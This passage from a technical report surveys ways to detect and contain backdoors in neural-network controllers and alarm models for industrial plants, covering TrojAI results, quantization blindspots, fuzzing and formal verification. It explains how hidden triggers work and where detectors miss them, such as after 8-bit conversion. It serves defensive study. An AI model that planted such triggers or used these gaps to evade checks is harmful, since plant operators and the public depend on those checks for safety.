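The mask $m$ sets where the patch goes, $\delta$ sets what it looks like, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The expression $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values, so it measures the size of the patch. The tester improves the patch step by step using gradients, which show how a small change to each input number would change the output.

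The tester then scores each class by dividing the distance between its patch size and the median size by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. A class with a score above 2 and a patch smaller than the median is probably an attacker's target.

In *Quantization Blindspots*, the search for a trigger took 1,000 steps for each class, or 43,000 steps for a model that recognizes 43 traffic signs. A trigger that works on only one kind of sign takes more computation to find, because the tester may have to search every pair of starting class and target class, and 43 classes make 1,806 pairs.

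#### Two classes, or none

The comparison between classes does not work when there are only two, as with the desalination detector's "normal" and "under attack". Two sizes always lie equally far from their median, so both classes score exactly 1 and neither can reach 2. Engineers could still search for the smallest change that silences the alarm. To judge whether that change is suspiciously small, they would need to compare it with the smallest changes that silence untampered detectors of the same design.

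Searching for the smallest input change that produces a given command is harder to apply to a controller, because its output is supposed to change with its input. A slightly higher tank level may be the smallest change that makes the controller close a valve, and closing the valve may be the right response. The search makes sense only if the tester has an independent estimate of the right command, for example from a conventional controller, and looks for small changes that make the model's command differ from it.

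Neural Cleanse also assumes a small trigger, but the water-network trigger covers 12 of the 43 input readings. A gradient search treats every input as continuous, so it may produce a trigger in which a pump is 40% on, even though the plant can only switch pumps on or off.

### Checking inputs while the model runs

STRIP tests each input as it arrives. It blends the input with many clean ones, 100 in *Quantization Blindspots*, and runs the model on every blend. If the input is an ordinary picture, the answers scatter. If it contains a trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer whatever the rest of the picture shows. STRIP measures the scatter by the entropy

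$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$. With ten classes, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 3.3 when it finds all ten equally likely. An unusually low average suggests a trigger.

The test relies on the trigger surviving blending. A sticker is still recognizable at half strength, but a trigger made of ordinary values may vanish. The stock-checking robot misbehaves only within a 20 cm square around its charging station. Averaging its position with positions from elsewhere in the shop would usually give a position outside the square, and the blended inputs would produce normal commands. Averaging a plant state where a pump is on with one where it is off gives a half-on pump, and an alarm model might well flag nearly every blend as abnormal.

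A continuous command has no class probabilities, so engineers would have to measure the spread of the commands instead. A method from TrojAI comes closer to what a plant needs. According to Reese and colleagues, the contractor Peraton applied many small disturbances to clean inputs and recorded how the model's outputs changed, which established a normal range. The method rejects a new input if its responses to the disturbances fall well outside that range. It works in principle with any kind of model or data, but it is more accurate when the tester can guess the type of trigger. In a plant, the disturbances could stay within each sensor's measurement error, which would keep the disturbed inputs realistic.

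The check requires extra runs of the model for every input. The small image network that Doumanidis and colleagues ran on a PLC took 1.17 seconds per answer, so 100 extra runs would take about two minutes. A plant would have to run the check on a separate, faster computer.

### Removing idle neurons

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor rather than find it. It assumes that some neurons serve only the backdoor and therefore stay inactive on clean data. The engineer runs clean data through the model, ranks the neurons by average activity, and deletes the least active ones. Retraining on clean data then repairs some of the damage to normal performance.

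The share of inactive neurons can also serve as a test. *Quantization Blindspots* flagged any model in which more than 0.1% of the neurons were inactive. That threshold is too low for a very small network. In the autoencoder with a first layer of 53 neurons, one inactive neuron is nearly 2% of the layer, and untampered networks often have a few.

Pruning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without fully removing the backdoor. In a TrojAI round on repairing image classifiers, the trigger still worked 24% of the time after simple weight pruning. Accuracy on ordinary images after pruning was 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for models that never had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also describe a method that corrects the model's internal activity as it runs. It cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% and 98% for the two groups, but its developers had trained it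 on 288 similar models, half of them with backdoors, and a plant rarely has such a set.

The main objection to deleting idle neurons from a controller is that some may be needed in emergencies. A plant's clean data consists almost entirely of normal operation, so neurons that respond only to a burst pipe or a failed pump look as inactive as those that respond to a trigger. Deleting them may remove the controller's response to a real fault, and a test on recordings of normal operation would not show the loss.

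### Five tests before and after 8-bit conversion

In *Quantization Blindspots* (December 2025), Rohan Pandey and Eric Ye examined whether these tests still work on models converted to lower numerical precision. They trained one backdoored image classifier on small photographs in ten classes and another on German traffic signs. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of the image, and 10% of the training images contained it. They then ran all five tests on the models at each precision.

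| Model | Precision | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Tests that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| Photographs | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| Photographs | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
| Traffic signs | Full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

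In Pandey and Ye's summary, the detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor kept working more than 99% of the time. The 20% was two detections out of ten, both by the same test. The study used only two models, one network design and one very simple trigger. It included no clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rates.

Four of the five tests found nothing even at full precision, before conversion. Pandey and Ye attribute this to using standard settings without tuning. But their published procedure also runs every test on clean data only. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs, but clean data contains neither. If the experiments followed that procedure, the failures are weak evidence about how well these three tests work.

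In the full-precision photograph model, the patch Neural Cleanse found for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, while the median was 282.1. In the 8-bit model, the patch size was exactly 27.9 for every class, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye think this happened because rounding turns the smooth surface the search moves over into steps, where gradients give little guidance.

The identical patch sizes may simply come from a limitation of PyTorch, the software Pandey and Ye used, which can run 8-bit layers but cannot compute gradients through them. Without gradients from the model, the search would shrink every patch in the same way. The 4-bit results fit this explanation, because they only simulated 4-bit weights and kept the arithmetic in floating point. Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser, yet Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model.

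If that is right, a plant can get Neural Cleanse working again by multiplying the stored integers by their step sizes and running the test on the resulting floating-point copy, which behaves almost exactly like the converted model. Pandey and Ye recommend testing before conversion, which is sensible for ordinary backdoors but would miss those that rounding activates. It is therefore safer to test both the original model and the floating-point copy of the converted one.

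### What TrojAI found

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 to develop software that detects backdoors in finished models. The programme ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. The evaluators trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually divided them into three parts. They published the first part for the competing teams to learn from. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST tested on the second part using machines without network access. The evaluators used the third part to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the hidden models through repeated submissions.

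The evaluators built 19,264 models, from networks of a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds on images, text, malware, network traffic and reinforcement learning, among others.

The evaluators first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They later switched to the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

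The two approaches that did best were trigger reconstruction, which develops the idea behind Neural Cleanse, and weight analysis. Weight analysis computes statistics for each layer's weights without running the model, such as the average, the extremes and measures of the layer's overall structure. It then trains a second classifier on these statistics from many labelled models to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The table compares one team's weight analysis results with the best reported trigger reconstruction results, in the rounds where Reese and colleagues give both.

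| Task of the tested models | Weight statistics, AUC | Trigger reconstruction, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Crossing a grid with a fixed layout | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a grid with a random layout | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

In the first four image-classification rounds, the best trigger reconstruction scored between 0.91 and 0.93.

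Weight analysis worked better on small models, and in one team's experiments detection got worse as the models grew. A large network can hold a backdoor in many tiny weight changes, but a small one needs larger changes, which are easier to detect. This helps plants, because most of their models are small. In a round on detectors of malicious PDF files, the models had only two to seven layers and 135 numeric inputs, about the size of a plant's alarm model. Weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 on these models, even though the attack was clean-label. But the PDF detectors were trained on labelled examples of both safe and malicious files, unlike an autoencoder trained on normal data alone.

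#### Controllers in simple worlds

The reinforcement-learning rounds are the closest TrojAI came to control. In the first, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger multiplied and shifted all the numbers the agent received, much like changing the gain and offset of every sensor in a plant, and made the agent walk into the lava. In the second round, the lava was in random places and the trigger was a cross of five lava squares. This pattern could occur naturally, though it rarely did, so an attacker would not have to falsify any readings.

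The near-perfect scores in both rounds show that backdoors in trained controllers are not inherently harder to detect than those in image classifiers. But the conditions were favourable, because the agents chose from a short list of moves and the teams could learn from more than 200 labelled agents from each round.

In a later round, the evaluators built 240 models that controlled a simulated wheeled robot with continuous inputs and outputs, which is more like a PLC-run process. The trigger was the way other objects moved around the robot, such as flanking or following it. When triggered, the robot drove at the obstacle instead of the target. The tables of scores for weight analysis and trigger reconstruction include both grid worlds but not this robot, so they don't show how well either approach handles continuous commands.

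#### Unfamiliar models

Detectors often did worse on models from a round other than the one they were built for. The evaluators tested this across three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. One team's August detectors did well on the August models, carried over a little to the December models and did poorly on the February ones. Another team's detectors did well on the December models and poorly on those from the other two rounds. A plant's alarm model would differ from any of these models much more than they differ from each other, because all three rounds used the same kind of task.

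Results improved with experience. The first team's February detectors also did well on the August models and fairly well on December's. Detectors tended to do better on the published models than on the hidden ones, which shows some overfitting. However, the evaluators saw no sign that teams had overfitted to the hidden models through repeated submissions.

Adapting the same basic method to a new type of task took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues say that a technique that works for images often fails for text.

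#### From a contest to a purchase

A plant should expect a larger share of its alarms to be false than the AUC suggests, because about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, and backdoors are probably much rarer in models on the market. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, nine out of ten flagged models would have a backdoor. If only one in 1,000 models on the market has one, fewer than 1% of flagged models would.

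False alarms were a major problem in the programme too. A detector can flag an ordinary weakness as a backdoor, because untampered models also learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. The evaluators call these "natural trojans". Such an alarm is still of some use to plant operators, since an attacker could exploit the weakness without having planted it.

The evaluators also selected for strong backdoors in at least some rounds. In one language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The poisoned alarm model that Kim and colleagues trained on water-treatment data accepted only 68.5% of triggered samples, and a weak backdoor like that might leave fainter traces.

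#### Models that write code

BAIT, a method for language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each possible first word and checks whether the model then continues with the same fixed text whatever the prompt was. BAIT had a perfect AUC in its TrojAI round, which had only 12 test models, and an average AUC of 0.98 on a larger set of 125 models.

The backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find because the evaluators had trained the models on fixed phrases. A model given the word "mercury" would often complete the whole trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". A poisoned PLC assistant writes a different faulty program for each request, so there is no fixed text for BAIT to find. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem. For generated control logic, checking the program remains the better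 option.

### What a plant can run

Which tests are possible depends mostly on what the supplier hands over.

| What the plant has | Tests it can run | Main difficulty in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| The model file alone | Outlier test on the last layer's weights | Needs several output classes |
| The file and some clean recordings | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, pruning | Built for classes and patches |
| The file and many similar models, both clean and backdoored | Weight statistics | Somebody has to train those models |
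| The file and the training data | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Operating modes look like separate groups |

The test that needs only the file comes from a TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger can turn any input into the attacker's class, that class has to accept a much wider range of internal activity than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large number. The tester adds up each row and computes

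$$Q = \frac{\text{largest sum} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest sum} - \text{smallest}}.$$

In an invented example with sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.4, $Q$ is 2.2 divided by 2.5, or 0.88, and the fifth class is suspect. The test takes a fraction of a second. It doesn't work for a controller with a single output, because it has only one row. In an autoencoder, each row rebuilds a different sensor reading, so we have no reason to expect similar sums.

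Testing weight statistics also needs no inputs once the second classifier exists, but building that classifier takes a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored. This is easier for a small plant model, because a network with 28,000 weights trains quickly. One TrojAI team reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 training models in experiments on small image classifiers. The plant would have to train the clean models on data it trusts, because training on a supplier's poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor. It would also have to guess what kind of trigger to put in the backdoored models.

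Comparing weights between models is harder because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the same weight can sit in a different place in two otherwise similar networks. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them helped a lot with models trained from scratch, raising the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small network that reads handwritten digits. But when all the models had started from the same pre-trained network, a weight's position carried useful information, and sorting lowered the AUC for one network design from 1.00 to 0.80.

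This matters when a supplier adapts one base model for many customers. The tester can then use the base model as a reference, subtracting its weights from the customer's model to examine only what changed. That would reveal something added for one customer, but not a backdoor already in the base model. A plant that can't get the training data could therefore ask for the base model. It could also ask for the full-precision version of its own model, since quantization can hide or imitate the patterns that testers look for in the weights.

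## Tests of the whole controller and limits outside the model

Engineers can also test the whole controller, with its model, control logic and firmware running together, and judge it by its effect on the process. They can add limits and safety interlocks, which work whether or not anyone has found a backdoor.

### Connecting a real PLC to a simulated plant

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real PLC to a computer that simulates the plant. The simulator sends the PLC the signals that sensors would send, receives its commands, calculates how the plant would respond, and sends the next readings. Doumanidis and colleagues used this setup for their desalination detector.

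The PLC runs the model as converted for its chip, so the test can expose a backdoor that becomes active only in the converted version. Engineers can also drive the simulated plant into states they would never allow in the real one, such as a nearly full tank with the inlet wide open. They can judge each run by its outcome, because they can see whether the tank overflowed without knowing the correct valve opening.

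The trigger still has to occur during the test, and a real PLC runs no faster than it would in the plant. If each run simulates a tank filling over four hours, one test rig completes six runs a day. Software copies of the PLC can run faster, but they run on a different processor, so they could miss a backdoor specific to the controller's chip. If the simulator's valves never stick and its motors never drift out of step, no run will contain the kind of trigger Wei and colleagues studied, in which the machinery responds slightly oddly to commands.

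An alarm model should stay silent when the plant is normal, so a test exposes a backdoor that suppresses alarms only if the trigger coincides with an attack or a fault. Engineers should therefore simulate an attack or fault every time they test for a trigger.

### Steering tests towards rare states

Random tests seldom reach a state that depends on several unusual conditions at once. Guided fuzzing is more likely to reach one because it uses the results of earlier tests. The fuzzer records which parts of the code run for each input. It keeps any input that reaches a new part and makes small changes to it.

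Suppose a fault appears only when three conditions hold, and a random test has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting each. A random test meets all three about once in a billion tries. If each condition opens a new branch of the program, a guided fuzzer can meet them one at a time in roughly 3,000 tries, as long as its changes don't undo the conditions already met.

In *An LLM-Driven Fuzzing Framework for Detecting Logic Instruction Bugs in PLCs*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied guided fuzzing to PLC firmware with a tool called LogicFuzz. It tests logic instructions, the firmware routines that a control program calls to perform tasks such as copying memory or moving a motor. The researchers tested 338 instructions on six production PLCs from Rockwell, Siemens and Wago.

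LogicFuzz has a language model write small test programs, based on the vendors' manuals and example code, with the calls in varying order. It runs each program on the PLC many times with different parameter values. To decide which parameters to change next, it gives each one the score

$$\frac{R_i}{n_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has changed parameter $i$, $R_i$ is the total reward from those changes, $K$ is the number of rounds so far and $C$ is $\sqrt{2}$. A change earns a reward if it reaches new firmware code or produces suspicious log entries. The second term favours parameters that LogicFuzz has rarely tried. After 100 rounds, it adds about 1.9 for a parameter tried five times and 0.6 for one tried 50 times.

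The researchers confirmed 19 bugs. The vendors had already fixed 15 of them in earlier firmware updates, and four were previously unknown. All 19 depend on particular data, such as a date in a valid format with an implausible year. Cheng and colleagues also describe a bug that depends on the pattern of calls: a stop command interrupts an unfinished movement, corrupts its memory and crashes the PLC. On a fixed budget, LogicFuzz raised 142 alerts, but only 44 when the researchers stopped it from varying the call patterns.

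LogicFuzz left much of the code untested, reaching at most 41.8% of the measured firmware blocks after 24 hours on each instruction. Random values reached only 7.5%. The researchers judged 55% of the 514 alerts in the main experiment to be valid, and sorting through them all by hand took four hours.

#### What a fuzzer for learned models would need

LogicFuzz tests firmware instructions, not learned models, and its measure of progress would not work for most neural networks. A network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so the first test would already run nearly all the code, and an input containing part of a trigger would not open a new branch.

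An adapted fuzzer would have to reward something else, such as a new combination of actuator states or a run in which the process came closer to danger. Rewarding new combinations would probably expose the impossible pump combination in the water network, if each run also included an attack. Rewarding danger would suit the traffic controller, whose trigger lies close to a collision. Neither would help much with a narrow trigger made of precise sensor values, because inputs that almost match the trigger may produce the same behavior as inputs far from it.

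The adapted fuzzer would also have to detect failures by checking the simulated process for an overflow or a missed alarm. LogicFuzz monitors runtime logs, status lights and network replies for signs of a crash or a hang, but a poisoned model that opens the wrong valve causes neither. If the model uses past readings, the fuzzer would also have to vary whole sequences of readings and clear the model's stored history between tests.

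Testing would also be slower. A LogicFuzz test takes about 0.1 seconds, so the 3 million tests needed to find a one-in-a-million trigger would take three and a half days on one PLC. They would take far longer if each test had to follow a slow process for hours. Cheng and colleagues also needed debugging access to the PLCs, which some devices don't allow.

### Proving that a command can't occur

Formal verification calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a region, not just for sampled inputs. Dantas's checker gives such guarantees for control logic, and other tools give them for neural networks.

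Take an invented controller for the inlet valve of a tank. Its inputs are the level $x$, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and a signal $s$, which is 1 when a standby pump is running and 0 when it isn't. The honest network has one hidden unit and ignores $s$:

$$h=\max(0,\;2x-1), \qquad y=0.9-0.9h,$$

where $y$ is the valve opening. The engineers require the valve to be at most 20% open whenever the level is 0.9 or higher. For $x$ between 0.9 and 1, $2x-1$ lies between 0.8 and 1, and so does $h$. The opening $y$ therefore lies between 0 and 0.18. The requirement holds for every level in that range, including levels nobody has tested.

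Now suppose that someone has poisoned the training data, and the hidden unit has become

$$h=\max(0,\;2x-1-0.8s).$$

The standby pump never runs in the plant's clean records, so $s$ is always 0 there and the two networks give identical outputs. But the engineers let $s$ take any value from 0 to 1 in the calculation. The expression $2x-1-0.8s$ then lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ can be anything from 0 to 0.9 and the proof fails. The worst case is $x=0.9$ with $s=1$, where the valve is 90% open on a nearly full tank. The engineers can find this failure without suspecting the standby pump, as long as they include every value its signal can take.

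As with control logic, the proof covers only the written requirement, so a network that shuts the valve on a nearly empty tank would pass this check. Alarm models are even harder to verify because nobody can describe every attack as a region of inputs. Engineers can write narrower requirements, for example that the alarm must sound whenever the reported level differs by more than a set amount from the level calculated from the flow readings.

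In larger networks, simple ranges become too wide to be useful. Suppose two hidden units both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives −1 to 1. Splitting the region into ten equal pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. But ten pieces along each of five inputs make 100,000 regions, and ten along each of the water network's 43 readings make $10^{43}$. The best tools therefore track how units depend on the inputs and split regions more selectively.

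A series of commands can lead to an unsafe state even if each command is acceptable. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) combines limits on a network's output with equations for the process it controls. The method estimates a region containing every state the system can reach, then checks whether that region overlaps an unsafe one. The result can be wrong if the equations don't describe the real process accurately.

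#### Current limits on network size

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verification tools on a wide range of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools checked | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | Bands of states around the target | 80 of 80 |
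| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole permitted range of states | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the range of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Mostly changes around recorded readings | 62 of 62 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes around single images | 18 of 18 |

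A backdoor's trigger can be anywhere in the input range, so the checks that cover the whole range matter most to a plant. In the competition, the networks checked this way had at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs. Such checks could work on a small controller for one tank or heater. The desalination detector has 28,000 weights, and 400 inputs if its 20-second window holds a reading every 100 milliseconds. It is closer in size to the aircraft-parts networks, where many checks changed only 2 to 16 inputs around a recorded reading. Those checks would not cover a trigger far from any recording.

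Small networks can also be hard to verify. The networks in the drone tasks were tiny, but only two tools solved all the tasks, and the next best solved 11%. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify, the best tool solved 63% of the tasks within the time limit. If a tool doesn't solve a task, engineers can't tell from the result whether the requirement holds.

One set of 60 tasks is especially relevant to backdoors because its designers hid violations that are hard to find with ordinary search methods. The two best tools found violations in 45 and 39 of the tasks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches by following gradients, found none.

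In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a reported violation, and the overall winner did so once. Running two unrelated tools is therefore a sensible precaution for any requirement that matters.

A proof also applies only to the version of the network that the tool analysed, so engineers still have to check the converted version. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, using a network meant to control a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. According to the slides in CERN's *BE ICS activities*, they compared a network verifier, a general theorem prover, a checker for PLC source code, and ordinary testing. Checking the PLC source code can reveal mistakes in translating the network, which a proof about the original would miss. CERN had not yet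 deployed the network when it made the slides.

### Limits, fallback controllers and interlocks

Some protection doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. The simplest kind is an output limit, a line of ordinary control logic between the model and the actuator:

$$u=\min\big(u_{\max},\;\max(u_{\min},\,g(x))\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the model's command and $u$ is what the actuator receives. A similar rule can limit how fast the command changes.

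A cap at the highest normal wheel speed would have prevented most of the surge in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Fixed limits would not have helped when the robot stopped or when the car in the traffic tests failed to brake.

#### Handing control to something simpler

A fallback controller is a simple, conventional controller that takes over when the process nears a dangerous state. It has to do so while it can still prevent the harm. In the single-lane traffic crash, the car was 2.17 metres behind the one ahead and closing at about 1.79 m/s. Braking at 2.98 m/s², as the untampered controller did, it would have needed

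$$\frac{1.79^2}{2\times 2.98}\approx 0.54 \text{ metres}$$

to match the other car's speed, if that speed stayed constant. Had the fallback waited until the gap was one metre, the poisoned controller would meanwhile have sped the car up, and braking would have taken about 0.84 metres. That leaves very little room for delay or sensor error.

The fallback also needs accurate sensor readings. In the attacks on the water network, an intruder may falsify a tank's level, and a fallback that reads the same sensor would let the tank overflow. Some processes, such as the distillation column at ENEOS Materials, don't have a simple controller to fall back on, so operators might set the valves by hand instead.

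#### Separate sensors and separate wiring

A safety interlock gives stronger protection because it is separate from the main controller. For example, a float switch near the top of a tank can cut power to the inlet pump whatever the PLC commands.

Cheng and colleagues showed why the separation matters by using one of their bugs to crash a PLC that was moving a motorized rail. The rail should have returned from position 5 to position 0, but it ran on to position 10, beyond its mechanical limit. An output limit in the PLC's own program would have stopped working when the PLC crashed, but a limit switch wired to the motor's power supply would have kept working.

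Interlocks can fail too, especially if they are programmable. In the Triton attack, which the same paper recounts, intruders exploited unknown flaws in safety PLCs to tamper with the emergency shutdown logic at a Saudi petrochemical plant. An interlock therefore needs its own protection from the network, and it shouldn't contain a trained model.

Engineers can also verify an interlock's program. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a PLC program that keeps people out of radiation areas at the FAIR particle accelerator. The program has too many configurations to test them all, so a team at CERN verified it formally. A second team wrote the requirements and a third developed the program, which made it less likely that one misunderstanding would affect both the program and its checks. The work found discrepancies, which the developers corrected.

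#### The demonstrations compared with the protections

The entries below follow from how each attack worked, not from experiments with these protections.

| Demonstration | Fixed output limit | Fallback controller | Independent interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's wheels surge to ten times the commanded speed | Prevents most of it | Helps if it reacts in time | A bumper switch could cut the power |
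| Robot stops short of its charger | No help | Helps if a rule covers lack of progress | No help, since a stationary robot counts as safe |
| Car accelerates gently towards the one ahead | No help | Helps if it brakes early enough | Helps if it has its own distance sensor and brakes |
| Alarm model ignores an overflowing tank | No command to limit | Fails if it reads the falsified level | A separate float switch stops the overflow |
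| Code-writing model produces a control loop that wears out its valve | No help | No help | No help |

The valve in the last row is an example of harm within the permitted range. Another would be a controller that keeps a chemical dose slightly too low for weeks. Interlocks guard against a few severe outcomes that engineers have foreseen, but a silenced alarm model can still hide less severe problems.

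Tighter limits would catch more of these cases, but they would also restrict a good controller. At ENEOS Materials, limits based on the operators' habits might have prevented some of the steam savings from Yokogawa's AI.

### What the joint government guidance asks for

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives official, voluntary guidance on these protections. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical processes, including PLCs. The US agency wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

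The agencies tell operators to test first on equipment set up for testing, then on "more realistic, non-production systems, including hardware in the loop". Operators should test the AI system in production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, but the agencies don't say how much is sufficient.

They say operators should know where their training data is stored, keep it under their own control and manage who can change it. They also call for protection against "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". These measures would help more against an employee who edits the plant's logs than against a supplier that trains a model on its own data.

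CISA and its partners want suppliers to explain how their products use AI, list the software components, and say where the models come from. They also want suppliers to warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and to let operators control when AI features are on. A component list would show that a product contains a model, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the model's weights.

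The agencies ask for failsafes that allow a return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, which would matter most at a plant where the fallback is manual control.

The agencies are unusually firm about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They base this on the models' unreliability, including invented answers, rather than on tampering. Their advice doesn't clearly cover a language model that writes an interlock program, which then makes the safety decisions as ordinary code. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or points at which a person can intervene.

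They list data poisoning as a threat but include no test for a hidden trigger. They recommend red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail, but don't specify which rare states or sequences to try. They also don't recommend a separate check of the model after conversion. An operator could follow all the testing advice using only scenarios from normal operation.

Some of the advice also works poorly against a backdoor. A performance threshold won't switch the AI off while the backdoor is dormant, and a silenced alarm model looks the same as one with nothing to report. The agencies also recommend continually updating models with new plant data. This can improve accuracy, but it also gives an attacker who controls a sensor a chance to poison the model gradually through repeated retraining. A plant that updates its models this way should keep the earlier versions and run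 the same simulated attacks on each new one, so that engineers can see whether it misses any that earlier versions detected.
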